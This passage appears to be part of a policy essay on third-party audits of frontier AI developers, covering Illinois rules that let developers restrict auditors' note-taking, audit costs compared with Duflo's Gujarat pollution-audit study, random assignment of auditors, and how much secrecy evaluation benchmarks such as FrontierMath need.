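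Developers have reason to worry that outside evaluators could leak a model's weights, its training methods or instructions for misusing it. Illinois lawmakers clarified how the audits would protect proprietary information after Anthropic and others raised concerns, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Under the act, developers can restrict copying and note-taking and require auditors to work on the developers' premises.

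These restrictions make leaks less likely but the audit harder to check. An auditor without notes may be unable to defend a disputed finding, and a second auditor can't repeat work that left no record. The developer could instead keep the auditor's notes and the test transcripts in a locked archive on its own premises, where a second auditor could read them. Illinois already requires developers to keep the unredacted report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

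Audits also cost money and staff time. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and that the benefit from lower pollution was about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. Nobody can make a similar estimate for a catastrophe that an AI audit might prevent. But a $5 million audit would cost any developer covered by the Illinois act less than 1% of its revenue. The public should worry more about a very cheap audit than an expensive one, since Gujarat's auditors charged less than it cost to take the measurements. Auditors could therefore publish how many hours they worked and how many tests they ran.

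Random assignment would be harder for AI than for factories, because few organizations can test the most advanced models and some of those already work for the developers. A new evaluator also needs time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need a lot of time to get started. If enough qualified organizations join California's registry, the state could draw auditors from it at random, as Gujarat's software does.

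Finally, some secrecy protects the test. But an evaluator who keeps the questions private can still publish the method, the sponsor's name and a list of who has seen the answers, and let a second team inspect the questions in private. The need to keep the FrontierMath problems secret, for example, did not require secrecy about OpenAI's payment for them.
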